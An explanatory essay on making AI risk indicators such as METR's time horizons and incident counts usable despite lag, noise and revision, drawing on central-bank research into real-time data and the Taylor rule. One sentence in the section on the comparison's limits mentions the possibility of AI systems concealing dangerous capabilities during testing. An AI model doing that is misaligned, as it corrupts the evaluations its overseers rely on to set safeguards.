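# Designing AI risk indicators that remain usable when they are lagged, revised and noisy

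## What is an AI risk indicator, and why does its published value change?

An AI risk indicator is a published number that people use as evidence about something they cannot observe directly, such as how capable AI systems are or how much harm they cause. For example, in February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a "50% time horizon" of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This means that METR expected the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert about 14.5 hours. In March METR found a mistake in its calculation and corrected the figure to about 12 hours.

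METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 changed between February and March although the model did not, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A change of that size can matter because companies and governments have begun to tie decisions to such numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies against a standard under which a company picks measurable stand-ins for the level of risk ("Key Risk Indicators") and strengthens its safeguards when one reaches a set threshold. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a policy of this kind and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own. If one of these policies had set a threshold at 13 hours, a company that used METR's February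 figure would have had to strengthen its safeguards for Opus 4.6, while a company that waited for the March figure would not.

### What the indicators measure

Input indicators measure what goes into a model, capability indicators measure what the model can do, and incident indicators measure what has gone wrong in use.

The usual input indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the finished model. But it is only indirectly related to harm, because two models trained with the same compute can differ in ability, and the figure contains no information about who will use the model or for what.

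Capability indicators include ordinary test scores, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and time horizons. The time horizon takes more steps to produce. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the institute starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do them. The average of their successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the length of the task. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for the probability *p* that it succeeds at a task of length *d*:

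*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *d*)))

The parameter β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The parameter *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which *p* equals 50%. METR infers *h*, which cannot be observed directly, from a few hundred tasks and an assumption about the shape of the curve.

The same curve also gives time horizons at other success rates. At *p* = 80%, the horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which for Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50% figure. The horizon varies even more with the kind of task. In a January post, METR (2026) reported that horizons for tasks that involve using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. So "12 hours" describes one model's performance on one population of tasks at one level of reliability. Anyone who uses it as evidence of risk has to argue separately that success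 on those tasks is relevant to the danger in question.

An incident indicator can be a count or a rate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). We cannot tell from the count alone whether AI use became more dangerous, people used AI more, or they reported more of what happened. A rate accounts for growth in use by dividing the count by exposure, the amount of AI use in which a given harm could occur. If AI use had doubled between 2024 and 2025, recorded incidents per unit of use would have fallen by about 22%.

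The count also depends on who collects it. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the database counted 362 incidents in all of 2025, while a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The two organisations find and count incidents differently, so a reader who switched from one series to the other would see a jump in incidents that did not happen.

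### Lag, noise, revision and vintage

A published value has two dates: the date it describes and the date of publication. Call the first *t* and the second *v*, and write

*y*(*t*,*v*) = *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*,*v*)

Here *y* is the published figure, *x* is the true value that nobody observes, and *e* is the error. The error depends on *v* as well as *t*, because the publisher may correct or add to a figure later. The table gives METR's 50% time horizon for three models, in hours, as the series stood on three dates.

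| Model and release date (*t*) | *v* = 31 December 2025 | *v* = 20 February 2026 | *v* = 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | no figure yet | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | not yet released | 14.5 | 12.0 |

The October column comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reports the contents of METR's data file on that day. Each column is a vintage, the full set of figures as they stood on one publication date. The middle column is the real-time data for a decision made on 20 February 2026, meaning the figures available then, regardless of what METR learned later.

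The gap in the GPT-5.2 row comes from reporting lag, the time between when a model first exists (or an event happens) and when the figure that records it is published. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, and METR added it to its page on 4 February. Some lags are much longer. In October, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon.

Lag would cause trouble even if every figure were exact. A decision on date *v* concerns the present value *x*(*v*), while the newest figure describes some earlier date *t*. The total mistake is therefore

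*y*(*t*,*v*) − *x*(*v*) = [*x*(*t*) − *x*(*v*)] + *e*(*t*,*v*)

and the part in square brackets is whatever changed in the meantime. For a slow-moving quantity it is close to zero. The longest time horizons, however, have been doubling about every 129 days on METR's current fit. At that pace, the true value grows by nearly 40% in two months, so a perfectly measured figure of that age is already well out of date.

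Measurement noise is the part of *e* that has no relation to the true value. Much of the noise in METR's estimates comes from the small number of long tasks. In a March review of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the Opus 4.6 result without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the review suggests that the drop probably just shows how far a few tasks can move a result.

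METR has put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Because these errors are multiplicative, the equation above applies when *y* and *x* are logarithms. In base 2, one unit is one doubling, so the usual error is about one unit in either direction. The March correction to the Opus 4.6 estimate was about a quarter of a unit. It drew attention because METR announced it on a particular day, but the uncertainty already present in the estimate is several times larger.

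Some errors are systematic. The mistake that METR fixed in March had tended to raise the figures for strong models and lower those for weak ones, which made progress look faster than it was. Running the same models on more tasks would not have averaged this error out.

A revision is a change to an already published figure for a past date, or in the table a change between two cells of the same row. Subtracting one vintage from another gives

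*y*(*t*,*v*₂) − *y*(*t*,*v*₁) = *e*(*t*,*v*₂) − *e*(*t*,*v*₁)

A revision is the difference between two published estimates of the same true value, so the true value cancels out and the revision measures only how much the error changed, not how much remains. A figure that has never been revised may be accurate, or nobody may have rechecked it, so its stability alone is not a reason to trust it.

The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4.8 to 5.3 hours in January 2026 because METR replaced its task suite with a larger one. A horizon on the new suite describes performance on a different set of tasks, so *x*(*t*) itself has shifted slightly along with the error, and a reader can't tell from the two published numbers how much of the difference comes from each. The later changes, from 5.3 to 4.9 for Opus 4.5 and from 14.5 to 12.0 for Opus 4.6, are true revisions, because METR kept the same task suite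 and corrected the calculation.

Comparisons between models should use figures from the same column. The horizon of Opus 4.6 is 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 in the February vintage and 2.4 times in the October vintage. Comparing the December figure of 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 with the February figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 would show a threefold increase, part of which came from the new task suite.

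Incident counts are also revised after publication. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, includes a warning that the database continues to change its figures, including those for past years. A reference to "the number of incidents in 2024" is therefore incomplete without the date the figure was looked up.

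### Why central banks are the comparison

Central banks have worked with late, noisy and revised figures for decades. They use those figures to make numerical decisions, so economists can later calculate what difference the errors made.

The decision is where to set the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that the bank controls. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. Broadly, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) raises the rate to slow inflation, the pace at which prices rise, and lowers it to support a weak economy. To judge the economy's strength, economists use the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without raising inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Current Stance of Monetary Policy Using a Taylor Rule* expresses the gap as the percentage difference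 between actual and potential GDP, where GDP is the total value of what the economy produces. Statisticians estimate actual GDP and revise the estimate as fuller data come in, but people can only infer potential GDP, as with the capability of an AI model.

A policy rule is a formula that sets a policy instrument from the values of indicators. The best-known example comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a rule that, with the letters changed to avoid a clash with the notation above, reads

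*i* = π + 0.5*g* + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

where *i* is the federal funds rate, π is inflation over the previous four quarters and *g* is the output gap, all in percent. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target. The 2 at the end is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that Taylor assumed for an economy in balance. When inflation is 2% and the output gap is zero, the rule gives a rate of 4%. If the gap is really zero but the first estimate puts it at +2%, the rule gives 5%, and the bank makes borrowing dearer for a boom that does not exist.

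Taylor measured the output gap as the distance of GDP from a trend line growing at 2.2% a year. Measuring it against an estimate of potential GDP instead can give a different gap for the same quarter. Using the trend line, his formula followed the actual federal funds rate closely from 1987 to 1992. The main exception came in 1987, when the Federal Reserve eased rates after the stock market crash.

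He did not want central bankers to apply the formula mechanically, partly because of timing. He thought three months was probably too short to average out temporary jumps in prices, but too long to hold the interest rate fixed when a recession is starting. Averaging over a longer period reduces noise but adds lag. An AI company faces the same tradeoff when it waits for more test runs before acting on a capability score.

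A few years later Athanasios Orphanides, an economist at the Federal Reserve, applied the rule to the figures that policymakers had at the time, in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (1998). He found that the recommended interest rates differed considerably from those that the same rule gives with revised data, and that the recommendations were still changing substantially a year after the quarter in question. Nobody has a comparable record for AI indicators, most of which are only a few years old, and this is the main reason to borrow from economics.

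The comparison has limits. The output gap moves around zero, since booms and recessions end, and a central bank knows roughly what a normal reading looks like, but AI capability has no normal level to return to. Many decisions about AI are also harder to reverse. A central bank that raised its rate because of a bad figure can lower it at a later meeting, but a company that has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download cannot withdraw them. Stelling and colleagues note that some of the possible harms, such as biological weapons made with AI's help, could be irreversible, which leaves little room for trial and error. They also raise the possibility of AI systems concealing dangerous capabilities during testing, which would make the error in a reading depend partly on the tested system's behaviour.

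## What did central banks learn from acting on figures that were later revised?

Central banks learned that a policy rule can look accurate on revised figures even though it would have produced quite different recommendations from the figures available at the time. Much of the evidence comes from Athanasios Orphanides's work on the Taylor rule. He measured how much revisions changed the rule's recommendations for 1987 to 1992, a fairly calm period, then examined whether the same problem helps to explain the high inflation of the 1970s.

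### Rebuilding what the Federal Reserve knew

To run the rule for a past quarter, Orphanides needed the estimates available in that quarter of nominal output (production valued at current prices), real output (the same production with price changes removed) and potential output. Dividing nominal by real output gives a price index, whose growth over four quarters is the inflation rate in Taylor's formula.

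The first official figures for a quarter come out the month after it ends, so Orphanides used the current-quarter forecasts in the Greenbook. Federal Reserve staff prepare this document before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the federal funds rate. The Federal Reserve releases Greenbooks after five years, so by late 1997 he could cover the whole period that Taylor had studied. He used the February, May, August and November editions, which appeared near the middle of each quarter, after the first official estimate for the previous quarter. All his readings therefore rest on about the same amount of information.

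Potential output was harder to reconstruct because Taylor had fitted his trend line to data that ran to 1992, which nobody had in 1987. Orphanides replaced it with an estimate that Federal Reserve staff were producing at the time. To check that this replacement did not explain his results, he applied the rule to revised data using each measure in turn. The two sets of recommended interest rates differed by a nearly constant amount, about half a percentage point.

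He then compared the real-time figures with the data as they stood in November 1994, after most of the revisions.

| Average for 1987–1992, in percent | Real-time data | Data of November 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.46 | 3.76 |
| Output gap | −1.25 | −0.23 |
| Rate given by the Taylor rule | 5.56 | 6.52 |
| Actual federal funds rate | 6.79 | 6.79 |

The rule gives an interest rate that is on average 0.96 percentage points higher with the revised data than with the real-time data, and in one quarter the difference was 1.99 points. About half of the average difference comes from revisions to the output gap and half from revisions to inflation. The inflation figures were revised much less, but the rule multiplies an error in inflation by 1.5 and an error in the gap by only 0.5.

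The gap between the rule's recommendations on real-time and revised data was large for a central bank. Its standard deviation was 0.58 percentage points, slightly more than that of the quarterly change in the federal funds rate (0.54). The rule's reputation also suffered, because economists had admired it partly for tracking actual policy so well, and it did so clearly less well on real-time data. Predicting that the interest rate would not change would have produced smaller errors than using the rule with the confidential Greenbook.

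Such errors were harder for a central bank to tolerate because they came to light too slowly to correct early. Orphanides recalculated each recommendation in each of the following four quarters and found that it could move by as much as 1.7 points within the year. But the average recommendation had risen by only 0.25 points after a year, about a quarter of the eventual 0.96. Waiting for the first official figures would not have solved the problem, because later revisions were nearly as large as the first.

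Revisions also misled people trying to explain past decisions. On revised data, the Federal Reserve seemed to have held interest rates below the rule in 1992, and some observers credited it with allowing for "financial headwinds" that were slowing the recovery. But the data available at the time showed a much weaker recovery than the revised data did, and on those figures the actual rate was above the rule throughout 1992.

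### Why rules estimated on revised data misdescribe past policy

Economists often infer the rule that a central bank seems to have followed by estimating how much it moved its interest rate, on average, when inflation or the output gap changed. The response to inflation matters most. If that response is below 1, meaning the bank raises its rate by less than the rise in inflation, the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) falls. Borrowing then becomes cheaper just when the economy needs restraint, which tends to make inflation unstable.

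Using the November 1994 data, Orphanides estimated a response to inflation of 1.57, close to Taylor's 1.5. The same equation gave 0.79 with real-time data. When he allowed for the Federal Reserve's habit of changing rates gradually, the estimates fell to 1.15 with the 1994 data and 0.10 with real-time data. Taken literally, an estimate of 0.10 means that the Federal Reserve almost ignored inflation during a period that many economists regard as a success.

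Orphanides thought it more likely that the equation was wrong. Interest rates take time to affect the economy, and Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, had told Congress that what mattered was conditions six to twelve months ahead or later. When Orphanides replaced current inflation and the current gap with the Greenbook's forecasts for four quarters ahead, the estimated response to inflation rose to 1.29. On revised data, forward-looking equations fitted worse than the one based on the current quarter, so an economist with only those data would probably have chosen the wrong description of policy.

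The sample has only 24 quarters, and the competing equations fit the real-time data almost equally well, so the results are weak evidence about how far ahead the Federal Reserve looked. They are better evidence that the choice of data vintage can reverse a conclusion, which Orphanides kept as a central finding in the version published in 2001.

Gerdesmeier and Roffia (2004), in *Taylor rules for the euro area*, ran a similar comparison for the European Central Bank's first few years. They estimated that interest rates responded more than one-for-one to current inflation when they used revised data. With real-time data, they found a response that strong only when they used professional forecasters' predictions of inflation. Their sample is also short, but their result is similar to the earlier one, for a different central bank.

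### The 1970s

The Great Inflation, the period of high and unstable inflation in the United States from the late 1960s through the 1970s, was a much harsher test for economists. Taylor later applied his rule to that period using revised data and found that the Federal Reserve had set interest rates well below what the rule prescribed. He took this as a sign that policymakers could have avoided the inflation by following the rule.

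*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) repeats the exercise with figures that the US government had published at the time, from late 1968 to 1979. The resulting interest rates were close to those the Federal Reserve actually set. The rule recommended low rates in the 1970s because official estimates showed output far below potential. The first estimate for the second quarter of 1975 put the shortfall at about 15%. The government reduced that estimate to 10% in 1977 and to nearly 8% by 1979, and later revisions reduced it further. The largest error in the estimated gap exceeded ten percentage points, enough to lower the recommended interest rate by more than five points.

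Several mistakes contributed to the error in the estimated output gap. Statisticians underestimated actual output after the recessions of 1970 and 1974, which could account for as much as five percentage points of the error in 1975. Officials also overestimated the growth of potential output. In 1970 they assumed 4.3% a year, which seemed reasonable because the economy had grown by 4.2% a year over the previous two decades. Between 1970 and 1998 it grew by only 2.8% a year. Officials lowered their assumption in steps to 3% in 1979, but the gap depends on the level of potential output, so each year of overestimated growth added to the earlier error.

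Officials also misjudged the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which inflation stays stable. They began the decade assuming it was 4%, while later estimates put it at about 6% or higher. By the rule of thumb in use at the time, each point of unemployment above the natural rate meant output was about 3% below potential, so a two-point error in the natural rate made output look about six points further below potential than it was.

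A central bank that follows the Taylor rule exactly can end up with high inflation in this way. Suppose the economy is at its potential but official figures persistently show it 6% below. If inflation is steady and the real interest rate is at its normal level of 2%, then *i* = π + 2. Putting this and the false gap into Taylor's formula gives

π + 2 = π + 0.5(−6) + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

which simplifies to 0.5(π − 2) = 3, or π = 8. The bank aims for 2% inflation and gets 8%, because inflation has to rise six points above the target before the rule's reaction to inflation cancels its reaction to the imaginary slack.

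Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, extended this reasoning to a version of the rule that uses forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Let *a* be the response to inflation and *b* the response to the unemployment gap. Underestimating the natural rate by *m* points then has the same effect as raising the inflation target by

*bm* / (*a* − 1)

With Taylor's weights, *a* and *b* are both 1.5, so a one-point error in the natural rate raises the effective inflation target by three points, as does an inflation forecast that is one point too low. Greenbook inflation forecasts between 1969 and 1979 were on average about one point too low, and Orphanides's estimate of the error in the natural rate was a little over one point. Together, errors of that size have the same effect as aiming for 8% inflation instead of 2%.

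FOMC meeting records suggest that policymakers relied on these estimates. In August 1970 the committee was evenly split before it decided to ease policy. One governor argued for easing because the staff's forecasts implied that output would still be 5.5% to 6% below potential in mid-1971. In May 1975 the staff advised that growth could be considerably faster without much effect on inflation. The committee did not ease further, and inflation still turned out higher than the staff had expected.

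Policymakers may not have fully believed the official figures, though. In 1976 the Federal Reserve kept its rate about two points above what the rule would have given on published data. The rule gives that higher rate if the shortfall is four points smaller than the official estimate, and the government revised its estimate by that amount in January 1977. Real-time data show which figures were available to officials, but they are only a guide to what officials believed.

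### What caused the Great Inflation?

Other economists put more of the blame for the inflation on how the Federal Reserve responded to it. *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) argues mainly against four of them, Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí, Mark Gertler and Taylor. They argued that before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, the Federal Reserve let real interest rates fall when expected inflation rose, and that Volcker ended this practice. If they are right, better estimates of the output gap would not have been enough to prevent the inflation.

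Clarida, Galí and Gertler used revised data as a stand-in for what policymakers had expected, and acknowledged that this made their results harder to interpret. Orphanides estimated a similar rule from the Greenbook forecasts and found a strong response to expected inflation both before and after 1979, but a stronger response to the output gap before Volcker. In his account, policymakers took inflation seriously but put too much trust in an estimate of slack that turned out to be badly wrong.

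Another explanation is that policymakers misunderstood how the economy works. Thomas Sargent showed how inflation can rise when officials think that accepting more of it will permanently reduce unemployment. Orphanides replied that Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the 1970s, and Herbert Stein, one of President Nixon's economic advisers, had already rejected that idea by the end of the 1960s. Their mistake was to underestimate the natural rate of unemployment. Stein later called the belief in a 4% natural rate "the most serious error" of Nixon's economic council, and Burns blamed the delay in noticing that the natural rate had risen and productivity growth had slowed.

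Orphanides's test is limited because it takes the inflation and output that actually occurred as given, although a central bank that had followed the rule from the start might have changed both. Estimating those changes requires a model of the economy, and the results depend on the model. In *The Quest for Prosperity Without Inflation* (1999), Orphanides ran such simulations with real-time data from 1965 to 1993 and concluded that economists were wrong to expect rules of this type to stabilise output without causing inflation. *The Decline of Activist Stabilization Policy* (Orphanides and Williams, 2003) added the public's expectations to the explanation. In its model, repeated policy errors lead people to expect higher inflation, which makes the original mistake more damaging.

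The explanations are compatible, and economists have not settled how much weight each deserves. Clarida, Galí and Gertler themselves mentioned excessive reliance on the output gap as a possible cause. But whichever explanation matters more, Taylor's comparison with revised data cannot show that his rule would have prevented the Great Inflation, because policymakers in the 1970s did not have those data.

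### Why a later observation can change an earlier gap

Correcting the source data faster would have helped only partly. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) showed that most of the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates comes from estimating a trend with data that stop at the present.

For example, suppose an economy's output is 100, 104, 108 and 110 in years 1 to 4. At the end of year 4, an economist fits a straight line to the four figures by least squares (the line with the smallest sum of squared distances from the data) and treats it as potential output. In year 5 output is again 110, and the economist refits the line to all five figures, with the first four unchanged.

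| Year | Output | Trend fitted in year 4 | Gap | Trend fitted in year 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.4 | −0.4 | 101.2 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 104 | 103.8 | +0.2 | 103.8 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 108 | 107.2 | +0.8 | 106.4 | +1.6 |
| 4 | 110 | 110.6 | −0.6 | 109.0 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 110 | | | 111.6 | −1.6 |

In year 4 the economy seemed to be slightly below potential. A year later, the revised estimate puts it above potential in year 4, because the weak fifth year makes the earlier slowdown look like part of a lower trend instead of a temporary dip. Under the Taylor rule, this revision would raise the recommended interest rate for year 4 by about 0.7 percentage points, too late for anyone to act on it.

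The trend estimate is least reliable at the newest date because there is data on only one side of it. When the series ends in year 4, that year's output has a weight of 70% in its own trend value, so the trend follows output closely whether the movement is temporary or lasting. Once data for year 5 arrives, the weight of year 4's output in that value falls to 30%, and year 5's output has a weight of 40%. The estimate of potential output in year 4 then depends more on output in year 5 than on output in year 4.

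Orphanides and van Norden looked for this effect in US data from 1966 to 1997, using eight methods of estimating the trend. For each quarter they calculated the gap in three ways. The first used the data available at the time. The second used the data published in 2000 but cut them off at the quarter in question, so it differs from the first because of corrections to the source data. The third used the 2000 data in full, so it differs from the second because it includes later observations. The table shows their results for the four simplest methods, including the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard way of drawing a smooth curve through a series.

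| Method | Typical size of final gap | Typical total revision | From later observations | From corrected data | Wrong sign in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 49% |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 35% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 41% |

Sizes are in percentage points. The final gap is a standard deviation and the revisions are root mean squares, so the two parts do not add up to the total.

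For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. With a straight-line trend, the real-time estimate had the wrong sign almost half the time. The line with a break did best, but only because the economist already knows that growth slowed in 1973. Orphanides and van Norden assumed that someone working in real time would have added the break in 1977, after several years of misleading estimates.

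The errors also persisted from quarter to quarter. Each quarter's revision had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.96 with the next, so averaging a few quarters would have removed little of the error. All eight methods underestimated the gap around the peaks of booms, when a central bank most needs to know that the economy is overheating. The Federal Reserve staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s, which were not purely mechanical, also had revisions larger than the typical gap.

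In Orphanides's study of 1987 to 1992, corrections to actual output explained most of the variation in the gap's revisions during the first year after each quarter. That finding is consistent with these results, because new observations keep changing the estimated trend long after statisticians have made most of their corrections.

More elaborate methods did not reduce the revisions. Inflation tends to rise when an economy runs above its potential, so inflation data should in principle help to estimate the output gap. But when Orphanides and van Norden added inflation to two models, the typical revision grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points in one and from 1.8 to 2.2 in the other. The richer models have more parameters to estimate, and the errors in those estimates outweighed the benefit of the extra information.

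*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that an unreliable estimate can still be useful if its publisher states the uncertainty correctly, because a forecast has not failed if the eventual value falls within the stated range. But the ranges that Orphanides and van Norden calculated were of limited use. In two models, the ranges were wide enough to match the revisions but almost always included zero, so a reader could not tell a boom from a slump. In the other two, the revisions were larger than the ranges implied, in one case about three times larger.

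### A data set for testing rules

Orphanides had to collect old documents by hand, but Dean Croushore and Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia compiled such data so that other researchers would not have to. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes their collection of vintages for the main US economic series, one for each quarter since November 1965. The vintage for August 1968 contains the data an economist could have seen on the 15th of that month, including output up to the second quarter of 1968.

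Croushore and Stark had worked on the project for eight years by the time they described it. Dating the figures was harder than copying them. Old publications often did not say when a revision had become available, so they had to work out whether each figure belonged in a vintage or had come out a few days too late. They also checked that the components of output added up to the total and plotted growth rates to find typing errors.

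Revisions can change even figures that are several years old. Data available in 1995 showed US business investment growing by 5.7% a year in the first half of the 1990s, but by 1999 that figure had been revised to 2.7%. This was largely because statisticians had adopted a new way of adjusting for prices, which had a big effect on the figures for computers. It was a change of method, like METR's switch to a larger set of tasks.

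Using real-time data does not always change the result of a test. Croushore and Stark used a simple statistical model to forecast output growth over the next year, first from the data available at the time of each forecast and then from the 1999 data. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with real-time data and 2.40 with revised data. The forecasts were so inaccurate that revisions hardly mattered by comparison, although the two sets differed noticeably at times, such as in 1976. The output gap is more vulnerable to revisions because it is a small difference between two large numbers, actual and potential output, and nobody can observe potential output.

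The collection is still available as the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. *Monetary Policy Evaluation in Real Time* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, 2008) reports that judging US monetary policy only on real-time data had become common practice by 2008. The paper assembled or extended similar data for Canada and the United Kingdom, whose central banks did not regularly release their internal forecasts, and used statistical models to approximate what those banks might have expected.

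### The same test for AI indicators

A proposed rule for AI, such as "strengthen safeguards when the time horizon passes 13 hours", should be tested in the same way, using only the figures that its users would have had. For each past decision date, the tester takes the vintage published by that date and works out what the rule would have required. If the rule depends on a trend, such as a doubling time, the tester has to estimate the trend again from that vintage alone. Otherwise later observations affect the result, as they did in the straight-line example. The tester can then compare each decision with the one the latest figures support, and count the false alarms and missed warnings.

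If the 13-hour rule were tested on METR's October 2026 file, Claude Opus 4.6 would not trigger an alarm, although the February figure would have triggered one. Using the right publication dates matters just as much. A test that dates GPT-5.2's horizon to the model's release in December, instead of to METR's publication of the figure in February, assumes the company knew the figure nearly two months before it did.

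The latest figures still contain errors that revisions have not revealed, so the test will usually understate the rule's errors. It also takes the historical record as given, a weakness it shares with Orphanides's work on the 1970s. A developer that faced a real 13-hour threshold might have delayed a model or tested it differently, which would have changed the figures.

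## Can revisions be predicted from the first release?

Users can predict some revisions from the first release, depending mostly on how the publisher produced that figure. When a revision is predictable, they should adjust the new reading on the day it comes out instead of waiting for the publisher to correct it. Otherwise, the first release is already the best estimate available, and adjusting it makes it worse.

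### News and noise

The economists Gregory Mankiw, David Runkle and Matthew Shapiro distinguished these cases in a 1984 paper on the US money supply. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) applied the distinction to gross national product (GNP), a measure of production similar to GDP.

The first release is *y*₁ and the true value is *x*, for which researchers substitute a much later figure. The revision is *r* = *x* − *y*₁.

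Under noise, the publisher measures the true value with an error, perhaps because only some of the firms in a survey have replied:

*y*₁ = *x* + *e*, with *e* unrelated to *x*

The revision removes the error, so *r* = −*e*. Because the first release includes the error, unusually high first releases tend to be revised down and unusually low ones up.

Under news, the publisher uses everything it knows to forecast the final figure, and later data add something that nobody could have known:

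*x* = *y*₁ + *n*, with *n* unrelated to *y*₁

Here the revision is *n*, and the first release contains no clue to it.

The same raw data can lead to either kind of revision. *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore, 2009) gives the example of a statistical agency whose incomplete sample points to economic growth of 1.2%. Employment has grown by 1.5% and productivity has recently been growing by 1.0%, which together suggest growth of 2.5%. Income data suggest 0.8%. If the agency publishes 1.2%, later revisions will remove sampling noise. If experience shows that the average of the three estimates is the best forecast, the agency can publish 1.5% instead, and later revisions will be news.

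### The two regressions

To find out which description fits, researchers collect many past revisions and fit two straight lines:

*r* = α + β*y*₁ + error

*r* = γ + δ*x* + error

If revisions are news, α and β should both be zero. When β is zero and α is positive, first releases are too low by α on average. A negative β means that extreme first releases tend to be revised back towards the average.

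If revisions are noise, the measurement error is unrelated to the true value, so γ and δ should both be zero. A positive δ means that first releases understate large movements in either direction, as a cautious forecast does.

The table gives the expected results, where var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation.

| | Pure noise | Pure news |
|---|---|---|
| β, the slope on the first release | −var(*e*) / (var(*x*) + var(*e*)) | 0 |
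| δ, the slope on the final value | 0 | var(*n*) / (var(*y*₁) + var(*n*)) |
| Spread of first releases | wider than that of final values | narrower than that of final values |

Revisions can fail both the news and noise tests, especially when their average is not zero. *Testing for News and Noise in Non-Stationary Time Series* (Hecq, Jacobs and Stamatogiannis, 2016) found that revisions to US real GNP were neither pure news nor pure noise, but only after allowing for jumps in the series, such as those caused by changes in definitions and methods.

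### How much of a surprising reading to believe

When an indicator is noisy, the best estimate of the true value lies somewhere between the reading and the average. Measure *x* and *y*₁ as distances from their average, and suppose a user estimates the true value as *k* times the first release. The average squared error of that estimate is

(1 − *k*)² var(*x*) + *k*² var(*e*)

A small *k* ignores real movements and a large *k* lets in too much noise. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives the value that makes the error smallest:

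*k* = var(*x*) / (var(*x*) + var(*e*))

The signal weight, *k*, is the fraction of a reading's distance from average that a user should believe. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 2 and errors have a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so *k* = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A user should treat a first reading 5 points above average as 4 points above, and expect a downward revision of 1 point. True values 4 points above average are more common than true values 6 points above, so the reading is more likely to be 1 point too high than 1 point too low.

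In this case, the discount reduces the typical error only from 1 to about 0.9. If the errors were as widely spread as the true values, *k* would be 0.5 and the average squared error would halve.

If revisions are pure news, the first release needs no discount. The best weight on the first release is always its covariance with the true value divided by its own variance. When *x* = *y*₁ + *n*, that covariance equals var(*y*₁), so the weight is exactly 1. If the publisher of the reading of 5 had already allowed for noise, a user who cut it to 4 would be correcting for noise twice. The typical revision could be 1 point whether revisions are news or noise, so a user can't tell from the size of revisions alone whether to discount.

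The best estimate of the final value is the first release plus the revision predicted by the news regression, or α + (1 + β)*y*₁, so the signal weight is 1 + β. This also works when revisions mix news and noise.

The formula discounts a reading towards an average. For a series that keeps growing, the user has to replace the average with the value they expected before the reading, such as a point on the trend, and discount only the difference between the reading and that value.

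### Evidence from economic data

Mankiw and Shapiro studied revisions to US GNP growth from 1976 to 1982, using figures with constant definitions. The revisions were large. If the preliminary estimate showed no growth in a quarter, one could be only 80% confident that the final annual rate would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%. But when they regressed the revisions on the preliminary estimates, the slope was −0.01 for growth after inflation, and neither interest rates nor share prices helped to predict the revisions. The standard deviation of growth rose from 4.0 points in the preliminary estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, which is also what one would expect if revisions reflect new information. They had only 28 quarters of data, and warned that they could have missed some predictability in so small a sample.

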